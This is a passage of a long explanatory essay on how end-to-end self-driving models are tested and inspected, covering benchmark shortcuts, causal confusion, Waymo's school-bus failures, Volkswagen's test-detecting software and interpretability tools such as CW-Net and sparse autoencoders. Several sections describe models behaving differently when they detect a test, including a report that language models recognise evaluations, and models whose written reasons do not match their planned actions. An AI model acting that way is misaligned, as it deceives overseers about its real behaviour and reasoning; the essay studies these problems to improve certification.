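The test allowed this partly because 73.9% of the data is driving straight ahead, where a car's present speed and direction predict its next three seconds very well. The car's motion also reflects what the human driver has already decided. If she has seen a pedestrian and started to brake, the network can predict from the deceleration that the car will soon be going more slowly, without detecting the pedestrian. The command also contains part of the answer, because the testers set it to "left" when the recorded car ends up more than two metres to the left within the next three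 seconds.

Dangerous paths could also score well. UniAD has an optional last step that moves its planned path away from other road users. Li and colleagues found that this step reduced the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the rate of road-edge crossings from 1.72% to 7.83%. Anyone who looked only at the two usual scores would have thought the step improved safety.

Zhai and colleagues call their own network "an impractical toy" and expect cameras and other sensors to prove better in the end. They found the fault in the test by removing an input and checking whether the score fell, which did not require reading a network's weights. Yet leading systems had been competing on this test before anyone published that check.

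### How later tests responded

NAVSIM, a benchmark from 2024, includes fewer easy stretches. According to *Enhancing End-to-End Autonomous Driving with Latent World Model* (2024), its makers resampled their data to reduce straight driving, and a model that relies on the car's own motion no longer does well. NAVSIM also replaces the distance to the human's path with a score for the quality of the driving:

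score = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) ÷ 12

NC falls to zero if the car causes a serious collision, and DAC falls to zero if it leaves the drivable area. Either one makes the whole score zero. TTC measures whether the car keeps a safe time gap to a possible collision, C measures comfort, and EP measures progress along the route. The other road users follow their recorded paths for the four seconds of the test, whatever the car does.

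In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked whether open-loop scores predict results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with 220 short routes in the CARLA driving simulator. Across seven systems, the old distance error had no significant relation to the closed-loop score. NAVSIM's score ranked eight systems in nearly the same order as the closed-loop test, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order.

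That is a big improvement, though the comparison covers only eight systems, and their results come from different papers. A high closed-loop score also doesn't mean a system is safe. SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight on NAVSIM but ranked fifth in the closed-loop test, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for driving too slowly. Across all eight, progress predicted the closed-loop score much better than collision avoidance did. A developer who used this score to choose between two models might pick the less careful one.

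In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Waymo searched driving logs for situations that make up less than 0.03% of ordinary driving and published 4,021 of them, each 20 seconds long. They object that NAVSIM's formula cannot handle a flock of birds, because a flock has no clear outline to measure a time gap to, and that it penalizes a car for leaving the road even to avoid a crash. In their test, experts rate three possible paths from 0 to 10, and a model scores well if its path is close to a highly rated one. The test is still open-loop, so a model never has to recover from its own earlier mistakes.

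### The brake light on the dashboard

The blind network is an example of a more general problem. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) explains the problem with an imaginary car. A network learns to drive by copying a human, using pictures that show both the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking.

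This rule could score well on a test that uses recorded driving. In a hypothetical ten-minute recording at ten frames a second, or 6,000 frames, the driver brakes 20 times. The light comes on one frame after she starts braking and goes off one frame after she stops. A network that brakes exactly when the light is on gets two frames wrong each time she brakes, so it gets 5,960 frames right, or 99.3%. On the road, it would never brake, because the light comes on only after the car starts braking.

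More recordings would not expose the problem, because the light behaves the same way in all of them. The recordings measure

P(driver brakes | light is on)

which is close to 1. A network that drives needs to know

P(driver brakes | someone switches the light on)

which is no higher than usual, because a driver doesn't brake for a dashboard light. Caruana's pneumonia model passed its test because of a similar gap.

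The symptom is that a model drives worse when it has more information. De Haan and colleagues printed the player's previous move on the screen of the video game Pong. A network trained on these pictures predicted the expert's moves on new recordings better than one trained on ordinary pictures, but it played worse. They found the same symptom in another team's experiment, in which networks learned to drive in a realistic video game. The network that received the car's past positions predicted the human's actions better than the one that didn't, but it averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4 and needed more than twice as many interventions. The results varied a lot between runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

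Their remedy was to train one network that could work with any selection of its inputs, have it perform the task using different selections, and keep the one that performed best. If a person was available to help, they could instead ask her what to do in situations where the selections led to different actions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) objects that they showed this only in simplified settings with a deliberately added misleading clue. It concentrates on the most common version of the problem, in which a network repeats the previous action. *GABRIL* (2025) still describes causal confusion as a common problem and tries to reduce it by using data on where people look.

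Closed-loop testing is good at finding this kind of fault. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes causally confused models as having low error in open-loop tests but performing poorly once they are in control. The fault is harder to repair. Engineers can cover a dashboard light, but they can't hide the car's speed, because the model needs it to determine how soon to brake. Tesla's network also takes in the car's own motion, which is sensible and doesn't show that the network relies too much on that input.

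### Shortcuts in a simulator

A model can also do well in a closed-loop test for a reason its designers didn't intend. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, noticed that the best systems in CARLA stayed on the road over routes of about 1.5 kilometres. This was suspicious because the systems had learned by imitation, mostly without the shifted pictures that Nvidia used in 2016, and so should have drifted off the road.

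The simulator gives each car a series of target points that mark its route, about 30 metres apart on average and always in the middle of the lane. Jaeger and colleagues trained a system called TransFuser with these points, and again with plain commands such as "turn right". With the points, it never strayed far from the route and completed 84% of it on average, compared with 56% with the commands.

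They then forced cars out of their lanes, and the cars steered towards the nearest target point. The expert in the training data always drove through these points, so the networks had learned to aim for them. Each time a car reached one, its accumulated error was cancelled. This works well when the next point is close, but if it lies beyond a bend, the car can cut the corner into oncoming traffic. In one such case, TransFuser had mapped the road correctly but still planned a path across it.

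The shortcut improved the closed-loop score, so it was not visible there. Jaeger and colleagues found it because they doubted a good result, changed one input at a time and put the cars in positions that the routes never produced. Replacing the part of the network that averaged away the layout of the scene and adding shifted pictures reduced collisions with fixed objects from 1.04 to 0.10 per kilometre.

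The researchers also found an unintended behaviour that made TransFuser safer. The expert that the networks copied used only four speeds: 0, 7, 18 and 29 km/h. TransFuser also drove at speeds in between, because a network that must give a single answer tends to average the likely ones. For example, it slowed slightly when approaching a green light that might change. When the researchers made a version pick the single most likely speed instead, collisions with other vehicles rose from 0.70 to 1.25 per kilometre. Nobody had designed the averaging to make the car cautious, so an engineer might have removed it as a flaw and made the car more dangerous.

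### Models that mention the obstacle and hit it

Current models often combine driving with language. They take in pictures, may write out some reasoning, and then produce a path. They can still pass a test for the wrong reasons. In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the pictures from the input of one such model, the three-billion-parameter Impromptu-VLA. Its error on nuScenes rose by only 7.1%. In a closed-loop simulation of dangerous encounters, its safety score fell by 14.6%, so that test depended more on sight. But the model collided in 77% of those encounters with pictures and 79% without them, so it handled the encounters badly either way.

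*Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports that vision-language models asked about a car's speed do better when the question includes the correct speed. When the question included a false speed, the models tended to follow it instead of checking it against the pictures, and scored worse than guessing.

The most detailed study, *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, tested Alpamayo-1.5, an Nvidia model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), one of whom works at Nvidia, built pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except that one had an obstacle in the lane. In the scenes with an obstacle, 58% of the model's planned paths ran into it.

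The model then drove in simulations reconstructed from real recordings, in which the car ahead either kept going or stopped. In 24 of these scenes the model had to brake to avoid the stopped car, and it hit the car in 13 of them. It slowed by about two metres a second, which was not enough. It hit nothing when the car ahead kept going.

The model's written reasoning poorly predicted what it would do. When the researchers turned a stopped car sideways across the lane, the share of reasoning texts that called for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. They treat this only as supporting evidence, because turning the car also changed the image. The planned speed depended heavily on the recent speed of the car the model was driving. On a set of unusual real scenes, removing that speed history changed the forward part of the plan about twelve times as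 much as blanking the cameras did.

A normal test could easily miss this. On recorded drives, only 2.5% of the model's paths touched an obstacle. People rarely drive fast towards a stationary object in their lane, so recordings hardly ever contain moments when a model would have to brake for one. Cercola and colleagues found only a handful of such frames in nuScenes. All the obstacles in their tests were simulated, and they don't claim to have measured how often a real car would crash.

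In this case, testing found the failure, and examining the model narrowed down its cause. The network contained information about the obstacle, so a better camera would probably not have fixed the failure. The model could also brake properly, since it avoided all 24 cars when the researchers used the obstacle's exact position to push its planning towards a stop.

Other models probably have the same problem as Nvidia's. Senna, a model from another team, chose to slow down or stop in 12% of cases both with and without a stopped vehicle in the way, even though it often mentioned the vehicle. A third model, VaVAM, got a perfect score for avoiding obstacles when the researchers fed it the same frame over and over, because the paths it planned were too short to reach anything.

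### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In Austin, Texas, cameras on the buses recorded Waymo's cars driving past instead. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Austin district had documented 23 cases by late January 2026, and that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. A lawyer for the Austin district wrote that a student was still in the road in one of the Austin cases.

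The federal road safety agency opened an investigation in October 2025. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo finished updating its software by 17 November and announced a recall in December. The recall covered more than 3,000 vehicles. On 20 November, the Austin district wrote that five cases that month had happened after software updates meant to fix the problem, and it asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at the start and end of the day. Waymo refused, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026).

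In November 2026 the agency opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026), into whether the fix had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying that most of the incidents happened after the fix. The fix was therefore incomplete, but it may still have helped, because the period after it lasted nearly a year, much longer than the part of the school year before it, and the agency has not made the total public. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

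By January 2026, none of the reported incidents had involved a collision, and Waymo said it was confident that its cars were safer than human drivers around school buses. That may be true, since five other vehicles passed the same stopped bus as a Waymo on 12 January. But Waymo's low injury figures can't establish this, because a car can pass many stopped buses without hitting a child.

Waymo's system has several networks and a separate checking layer, and the company hasn't explained publicly what went wrong in each case, so it would be wrong to blame the failures on one opaque network. A person made the mistake on 12 January. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that the car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant the question, "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove on.

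A better test could have found the fault before the schools did. Engineers could have parked a school bus on a closed road and varied the lights, angles and traffic. Waymo could check the fix during ordinary driving, since it says its cars meet school buses thousands of times a week. By the rule of three, 30,000 encounters without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the cars fail less than once in 10,000 encounters, which would take ten weeks to test at 3,000 encounters a week.

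Violations are hard to identify from the car's own log, because if the software misreads a bus's lights, the log will show a car correctly passing a parked bus. Austin's schools had installed cameras on the buses to monitor human drivers, and these provided an independent record. Inspecting the software would help most with the repair, by showing which other buses and lights would cause the same mistake.

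### Volkswagen's test mode

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests for years because their software detected when a test was under way. The engine controlled its pollution properly during a test but emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road. Engineers wrote this software on purpose, whereas a network picks up a shortcut in training. In both cases, the test measures behaviour that does not carry over to the road.

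In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements from equipment carried in cars on the road. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and another 5 to 20 times, though both had passed in the laboratory. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator retested them and found that emissions were still too high. In September 2015, after the authorities made clear they would not approve its new models without an explanation, the company admitted what it had done.

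People who trust tests can point out that a road test in ordinary conditions caught Volkswagen without anyone having to read the code, even though the company was trying to hide the truth. But the official test had missed the problem for years, and the road measurements did not show the cause, so Volkswagen had more than a year to offer other explanations.

Moritz Contag and colleagues analyzed the code in the cars' engine computers in *How They Did It* (2017). The code compared the distance a car had covered since starting with the distances in the official test schedules, which are public. While the car stayed close to one of those schedules, the software treated the drive as a test. Once the researchers knew what to look for, they wrote a program to search about 900 versions of engine software, which was far faster than testing that many by driving would have been. They found signs of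 such a device in more than 400.

Their method depended on people having written the code, which stored the schedules as curves that an expert could recognise. A neural network that had learned to tell a test from ordinary driving might contain nothing so recognisable, but the road measurement would work just as well on it.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, reported in September 2025 that language models sometimes recognise that they are being evaluated, and that this can make them behave better. No published study appears to have found the same in a driving model. There is some evidence that driving models are sensitive to how a simulator looks. Cercola and colleagues fitted a simple detector to tell from Alpamayo's internal activity when the model had registered an obstacle, and the detector stopped working in a different simulator. This shows only that the activity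 changes with the style of the images.

If a model learns only from recordings of human driving, nothing in its training teaches it to drive differently in a simulator than on a road. But if developers then train it further by rewarding good scores in a simulator, it could pick up habits that work only there. Engineers can check for this by rebuilding ordinary road encounters in the simulator and comparing what the car does there with what it did on the road. They can't make the same comparison for the most dangerous encounters, because the road test would need a dummy in place of a pedestrian, and the model may react differently to a dummy.

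## What can researchers see inside a driving model today?

A tester can't send a car towards a real pedestrian to find out whether it reacts as it did to a dummy. If engineers could see which internal values changed when the dummy appeared, and how those values affected the brakes, they would have some reason to expect the same reaction to a person. Researchers have spent about a decade building tools to show this. Several now work on real driving models, although none fully explains one.

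### Heat maps

The earliest tools marked the pixels that influenced an output. In 2017 the Nvidia team that had built the 2016 steering network traced the network's strongest internal activity back to the camera image. This highlighted lane markings, the edges of parked cars and the border between road and grass. When the team shifted only the highlighted areas sideways, the steering command changed nearly as much as when they shifted the whole image. Shifting everything else had a much smaller effect.

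Without a test like that, a heat map can mislead. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced an image network's learned weights with random numbers and found that some popular kinds of map hardly changed, so those maps can't show what the network learned.

In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) describe problems with heat maps that are particular to driving. Some influences on a driving decision, such as the weather or the car's own speed, have no particular place in the picture. In one model they studied, the structure of the image network tended to produce bright patches in the centre of the picture, whatever the network was responding to. Drivers should be paying attention to the centre too, so a false patch there would look reassuring. For a certifier, a heat map is mostly useful for choosing what to move or remove in the next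 test.

### A map that the planner may never use

Many driving models can also display what they have detected, such as lane lines and other vehicles, along with the vehicles' likely paths. An engineer can compare this display with the camera image. If a woman beside a parked van is missing from the display, the engineer has good reason to worry. Even if she appears, the planner may not use that information.

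The reason is how most of these networks are built. The early layers turn the camera pictures into a grid of learned values. One output layer, called a head, uses the grid to draw the map, and another uses it to plan the path. Training makes the grid hold information for both heads, but each head has its own weights. The planning head may depend on the values related to the car's speed and give almost no weight to the values the map head uses to draw the woman.

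PARA-Drive, which Xinshuo Weng and colleagues presented in 2024, has its heads side by side in this way. Engineers can switch off the heads that draw the map and forecast traffic, and the system still plans and runs nearly three times faster. The planner never receives the map that a person would see on a screen.

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, built a small planner with a similar extra output, a map of the estimated distance to everything in the picture. The planner doesn't use the map, which is there to improve training by forcing the shared layers to preserve the geometry of the scene. The researchers criticize extra outputs in general for failing to identify the internal features that a planner uses to produce or choose a path.

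In other designs the planner receives the detected objects but may still give them little weight, as VAD did in Li and colleagues' test with blank pictures.

Engineers can test whether the planner uses the objects a model detects if those objects reach the planner in a form they can edit, such as a list. Suppose the car plans to stop for a woman standing in the road. The engineers delete her from the list, leave everything else unchanged, and run the planner again. If the new path runs through the place where she was standing, the planner was using that entry. If the car still stops, either the planner got the information some other way or it had another reason to stop, such as a red light. Some models instead produce the detected objects and the path as separate, parallel outputs. Their planner doesn't read a list that engineers could edit, so the detected objects show only that the information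 was available to it.

Readable scores have a different weakness. GTRS, one of the models Motzkus and Bernhard examined, rates each candidate path separately for progress, collisions, traffic lights and other qualities. Its traffic-light score is highest when the scene contains no traffic light. If the network misses a red light, a path through it could therefore score as well as a path through a junction with no light. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that future models should score evidence of a violation directly, so that a high score means the network has detected such evidence.

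### The concept display in Motional's car

The Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, makes the planner use the same values that people read. Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional developed it. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) described a first version. The journal Nature published the final paper on 2 September 2026, the same day MIT News published *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*.

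Motional's planner turns sensor data into an internal summary of the scene, and a final stage uses the summary to score possible paths. CW-Net sits between the two and converts the summary into concepts that people chose in advance, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", each with a probability. The final stage then scores the paths using these concepts. The team trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled examples and also trained it to imitate the original planner's decisions. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Momchil Tomov of Motional, one of the CW-Net paper's senior authors, compares CW-Net with leading planners and reports a difference in driving performance of less than 1% (Tomov 2026).

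The team put CW-Net in a real robotaxi on a private track, with an experienced safety driver at the wheel. In one test the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. The display gave the reason as "approaching stopped vehicle", though there was no such vehicle. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone.

In another test, the car stopped for a cyclist every time, so the driver thought the planner was responding to the cyclist. But the "close to cyclist" value stayed low, and the driver became more careful. Later analysis showed that the planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and that a separate emergency system had braked each time. According to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, the car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but nobody had set up this experimental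 planner to receive data on cyclists.

The cyclist case is an excellent example of a car passing a test for the wrong reason, but it is weaker evidence that certifiers need to see inside a network. The fault was in the configuration, which an engineer could have looked up, and a log of which system had applied the brakes would have raised the same suspicion. With the display, the driver noticed a problem before anyone had gone through the logs.

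The track tests were demonstrations with very few people, so the team also ran larger studies online. The Rundown reports that one study included nine Motional experts and 30 other people. Another analysed data from 99 people and compared the concept display with information about speed and steering. In both studies, the explanations helped people predict what the car would do. The 2024 version of the paper reported an online study with 120 participants. Neither the track tests nor the online studies measured whether people would prevent more crashes.

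Tomov writes that the team collected data with CW-Net on the private track and on public roads around Las Vegas, but The Rundown says that a person drove the car for the public-road recordings. The evidence of how CW-Net behaves when its planner controls the car therefore seems to come from the track.

The display can also be wrong about the road. In the 2024 version, the concept predictions were 54% accurate. An explanation that is wrong about the road can still correctly describe why the car acted, since the car near the cone did stop because its planner had registered a vehicle. A person therefore has to read "approaching stopped vehicle" as a statement about the planner and look at the road to see what is actually there.

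The probabilities may also carry information that the concepts' labels don't describe. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues reported in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that a network trained to recognise the handwritten digits 4 and 5 produced probabilities that helped a second network distinguish odd digits from even ones, among digits that were neither 4 nor 5. Small differences between low probabilities carried the extra information. In a car, the concepts would still determine the path, but a "close to cyclist" value of 0.12 instead of 0.14 might likewise give the final stage information about the width of the lane.

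A certifier could use CW-Net to check a claim in a safety case. For example, the maker could replay 1,000 recorded encounters with cyclists and report how often the cyclist concept rose before the planned speed fell. This works only if the certified car runs the version of the planner that contains the concept layer. If the maker sold cars with the original planner and used CW-Net to explain them, the explanation would come from a separate model, and Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations would apply again.

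### How a sparse autoencoder works

CW-Net is limited to concepts that people thought of. Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder, a small network, to search for concepts that a larger network formed during training, including ones people hadn't thought of.

A single value inside a neural network rarely has a single meaning. Many researchers think this happens because a network has more things to represent than it has values, so it represents each thing as a pattern across many values, and the patterns overlap.

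Suppose a network had only two internal values. A pedestrian adds (1, 0) to them, a van adds (0, 1) and a wet road adds (0.6, 0.8). If the values are (1.2, 1.6), an engineer reading them one at a time would conclude that there was a pedestrian and a van. They are also exactly twice the wet-road pattern, which is a simpler explanation because it needs only one feature. A sparse autoencoder is trained to find patterns that explain a network's values with few features across a very large number of scenes.

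Gagvani and colleagues applied the method to their planner, which uses one front camera. For each scene, just before it generates paths, the planner has a list of 384 numbers that combines the picture, the car's recent motion and the route instruction. After rescaling, call this list x. The autoencoder first calculates

z = ReLU(TopK(W₁x, k))

The table of weights W₁ gives each of 384 possible features a score for this scene. TopK keeps the k highest scores, here 24, and sets the rest to zero. ReLU sets any remaining negative score to zero. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the original list from these few numbers:

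x̂ = W₂z

Each column of W₂ is one feature's pattern, like (0.6, 0.8) in the example, and the calculation adds up the active patterns in proportion to their scores. Training adjusts both tables to reduce the reconstruction error

‖x − x̂‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences between the original numbers and the rebuilt ones. An extra term in training revives features that have stopped being active. The planner itself stays frozen throughout, and nobody tells the autoencoder what a pedestrian is.

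The result is 384 unnamed features. To name one, researchers look for what the scenes where it is most active have in common. They can then edit a picture, such as by turning a green light red, and see whether the feature's activity changes. Finally, they can raise the feature's value by hand, rebuild the list and let the planner continue. Only this last step tests whether the planner uses the feature as its name suggests.

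### A good match and a weak lever

Gagvani and colleagues looked for features that tended to be active together across 106,360 scenes. They found four groups, which matched driving straight slowly, driving straight fast, turning left and turning right. From the most active group alone, they could tell whether the route went left, right or straight with 98.3% accuracy.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the autoencoder recovered the route instruction, which the engineers had given the planner as an input. Recovering a known input is a sensible check of the method, but it reveals nothing unexpected about the planner. The accuracy was also uneven, at 99.8% for driving straight and 86.4% for right turns.

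The researchers measured how much the features depended on the camera by running 9,000 pictures through the planner, each with every combination of three route instructions and two histories, a stopped car and a car moving at about 6 metres a second. The picture alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. The remaining two-thirds came from the instruction and the car's motion. These shares depend partly on the chosen histories, but they fit the finding that a network can score well on recorded drives without a camera.

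The harder test was whether the features affect the car's driving in the way their apparent meanings suggest. The researchers used an image-editing model to turn green lights red and to add stop signs and pedestrians, and noted which features responded. They then raised those features one at a time in unedited scenes. If a feature goes up when a light turns red, raising it should make the car brake more.

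It did so in 61% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, which means the response explained only about 3% of the variance in that effect.

Some features worked much better. Raising feature 137 increased braking in all 64 scenes tested, and larger increases generally produced more braking. But the researchers could not have reliably identified this feature from its response to red lights. They also compared each feature's natural association with an output to the effect of raising the feature on that output. For path curvature, the two pointed in the same direction in only 40% of cases. A feature can be active in curves without making the car turn.

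Faulty edits may explain part of the weak result. In one picture the editing model added a stop sign in an odd place and deleted some parked cars, and in another it put a pedestrian on a pavement where no driver would need to brake. In a third, it added a clear stop sign, but the planned path became only slightly shorter, so the fault there may have been in the planner rather than the edit.

A small added network that used the features to correct the planner's choice of path reduced the planner's average error by 3.44%. The same kind of network using the raw internal numbers reduced it by 2.74%, so most of the benefit was available without making those numbers readable. All these tests were open-loop. Nobody has checked what happens when raising a feature slows the car and so changes the next camera picture.

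### Faults that engineers found inside two models

Motzkus and Bernhard applied sparse autoencoders to two larger models, iPad and GTRS, which they tested on NAVSIM recordings. They inserted the autoencoders just before the stage that scores candidate paths, so they could see how the active features differed between paths through the same scene.

When researchers removed the rear camera's image from the input to the driving model iPad, none of the features changed. They also found that the rear camera had no measurable effect on the model's predictions, and concluded that the model had not needed the camera to do well on its training data. They suspect that other models trained on NAVSIM may have the same fault.

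A certifier would want to know this, because a safety case might list the rear camera as the way the car detects a fast-approaching motorcycle before changing lanes. The camera would produce a sharp picture, but the network would ignore it. However, an engineer could have found the fault without an autoencoder, by disconnecting the camera in a replay and comparing the planned paths. Zhai and colleagues exposed the weakness of the nuScenes test in much the same way.

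The finding about GTRS depended more on examining the network's internal features. Several of them responded to a car ahead. As expected, these features affected the collision scores, more strongly for paths that would have hit the car. But they also affected the traffic-light score. In the recordings, a close car in front often means a junction or a queue at a red light, so the network seems to have learned to use the car as a clue to the light.

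Testers could therefore try a red light with no car waiting at it. The network might be less likely to stop there, and a tester who had only driven in city traffic could easily have missed this weakness. It is uncertain whether the network would run the light, because the method ranks each feature against the strongest influence on the same score. A feature can therefore look important even when every influence on that score is small. GTRS also scored 0.999 out of 1 on traffic lights in the NAVSIM tests, which leaves little room for a serious fault on those recordings.

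### Three features without a name

Motzkus and Bernhard then tried to improve GTRS by switching features off. They chose feature 177 because it had a negative influence on several scores, and added features 59 and 71, which were closely correlated with it. They set all three to zero in every scene and reran the driving test.

| Score, from 0 to 1 | With the autoencoder inserted | With the three features switched off |
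|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Avoiding collisions the car would cause | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress along the route | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The improvement over the original model was smaller, about 0.07. Inserting the autoencoder had lowered the overall score from 0.524 to 0.496, because the numbers it rebuilds differ slightly from the originals. About 0.03 of the improvement only made up for that loss.

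A different autoencoder, with 1,024 features, raised the score to 0.552 before any were switched off. Small disturbances in this part of the network can evidently move the score by a few hundredths in either direction. Switching off the three features improved the score by more than that, but some of the improvement may have little to do with what those features represent.

Nobody knows what features 177, 59 and 71 represent. Motzkus and Bernhard named other features, including one for yellow road markings at left turns, but not these. They describe the car as more conservative after the removal, since it gave up risky paths that made fast progress, but this does not show what the network had been detecting.

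A maker might want to ship this change, because it needs no retraining and the car leaves the road less often. A certifier would find it harder to accept. Removing feature 177 is probably a good repair if the feature made the car tend to hurry through every junction, but if it also helped the car get out of the way of an ambulance, removing it has introduced a fault that the NAVSIM recordings might not reveal. Without knowing what the feature does, the certifier has to treat the change like any other update and rely on new tests.

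The two tables of weights also need some scrutiny, because the autoencoder behind them missed some information that matters for driving. It reproduced 99.5% of the variation in the network's internal numbers, but the driving score fell by 5% when the researchers replaced those numbers with its output.

### When a model gives its reason in English

Some models write out their reasons, as Alpamayo-1.5 did in Cercola and colleagues' tests. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how Nvidia trained an earlier version. That version might write, for example, that it will slow down because a pedestrian is stepping off the kerb.

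Nvidia first trained Alpamayo-R1 on driving clips with written explanations prepared by people and automatic labelling tools. Each explanation links a decision to the things in the scene that justified it. This training teaches a model to write plausible reasons and plan plausible paths, but the two can still disagree. For example, the model might write that it will yield to a pedestrian but plan a path that continues at full speed.

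A second stage of training tries to prevent this. The model produces several answers for the same scene, and the training program makes the answers with higher rewards more likely in future. One reward comes from another large model that grades the written reason, and another from the quality of the path. A third rewards agreement. For this, a program translates the planned path into simple actions, such as braking or steering left, extracts the intended action from the text, and compares them:

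agreement = 1 if the text and the path match in both speed and direction, otherwise 0

Nvidia reports that this stage of training improved agreement by 37% and the graded quality of the reasons by 45%. Since agreement can't exceed 100%, it must have been at most 73% before. So in more than a quarter of cases, the model that had only learned from examples gave a reason that didn't match its own path or that the program couldn't interpret.

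High agreement is easy to achieve on ordinary roads. Suppose a car keeps its speed and lane in 950 of 1,000 scenes. A program that always writes "the lane is clear, so keep going" would agree with the path 95% of the time without using any data about the road. A useful test would need many scenes in which the car has to brake or swerve, with agreement reported separately for those scenes.

### Does the plan depend on the reason?

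Even if the model's text always matched its path, the model might not be acting on what it writes. It could choose a path from the car's recent speed and write a sentence to match. It would get the same reward for agreement as a model that reasons first and then follows its conclusion, because the text and the path match in both cases.

To tell them apart, someone has to change the reason and leave the scene alone. In symbols, the comparison is between

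P(car brakes | scene, someone sets the reason to "stop")

and

P(car brakes | scene, someone sets the reason to "keep going")

If the two probabilities are the same, the reason has no effect on braking in that scene, however sensible it sounds.

Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic used this approach on language models in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut the written reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then let the model finish. This often changed the final answer on some tasks but almost never did on others. On most tasks, larger models tended to depend less on their written reasoning. Because a model's dependence on its written reasoning can vary by task, a driving company would have to test its own model in the kinds of scene that matter.

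The best-known study of the question in driving is *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), by Xurui Song and colleagues. Its subtitle refers to a "reasoning-planning disconnect". The researchers built a set of questions and answers from nuPlan driving data, with written reasoning that leads to each plan. They kept this reasoning separate from the information a model receives directly, such as the car's own motion and the navigation instruction, so they could remove either one and measure the effect on planning.

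Removing the car's motion and the navigation instruction lowered the planning scores sharply, while removing the written reasoning made only a small difference. This was true both of models trained on examples and of those trained further by reward. Song and colleagues found that, while planning, the models gave weight mostly to the motion and navigation data in their input. They propose that the reasoning is a by-product of training rather than the source of the plan.

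An unchanged score doesn't quite prove that a model ignores its written reasons. A model trained without them may learn another way to reach the same plan, which would show only that the reasons are unnecessary. The analysis of the models' internal weighting is more direct evidence, but a large weight doesn't always mean a large effect. Changing the text inside one trained model would be a cleaner experiment.

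The weak link that Cercola and colleagues found between Alpamayo-1.5's written reasoning and its plans points the same way.

Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, which was trained to write reasons for its driving, planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version trained to produce only paths. This is a good argument for training with reasons, but a weaker one for trusting them. They may help in the way that the depth drawing helped the planner with one camera, by improving the shared layers during training. The plan could then improve without depending on the sentence that appears on the screen.

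For now, a certifier can best use the model's written explanations as suggestions for tests. If the model writes that it stopped for a pedestrian, an engineer can edit the pedestrian out of the recording and see whether the car still stops. An explanation can also be true but omit what matters most, such as when it correctly states that the car will slow for an obstacle but not that the car will still hit it.

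### Finding a fault and ruling out the rest

One clear fault can be enough for an authority to refuse approval. If an inspection finds that a network ignores its rear camera, the authority can reject the car without understanding the network's other features. To approve the car based on an inspection, it would need to know that the inspectors had not missed anything dangerous, and current methods are much worse at establishing this than at finding individual faults.

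These methods work best on what is common. Gagvani and colleagues excluded 125 of their 384 features when looking for groups of features that go together, because each was active in fewer than 0.5% of scenes, too few for a reliable estimate. A feature for a fallen power cable would be among those excluded. Such a feature might not exist at all, because a scene that appears once in a million frames adds almost nothing to the average reconstruction error, so training is unlikely to produce a feature for it.

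Motzkus and Bernhard consider a complete dictionary of named features generally unfeasible. Having one would be a huge step forward, but it wouldn't settle how features act together. For example, the planner may respond differently to a pedestrian when the features for rain and a left turn are also active. There are about 10³⁸ ways to choose 24 active features out of 384, and nobody knows which of these combinations will occur on a road, though most never would.

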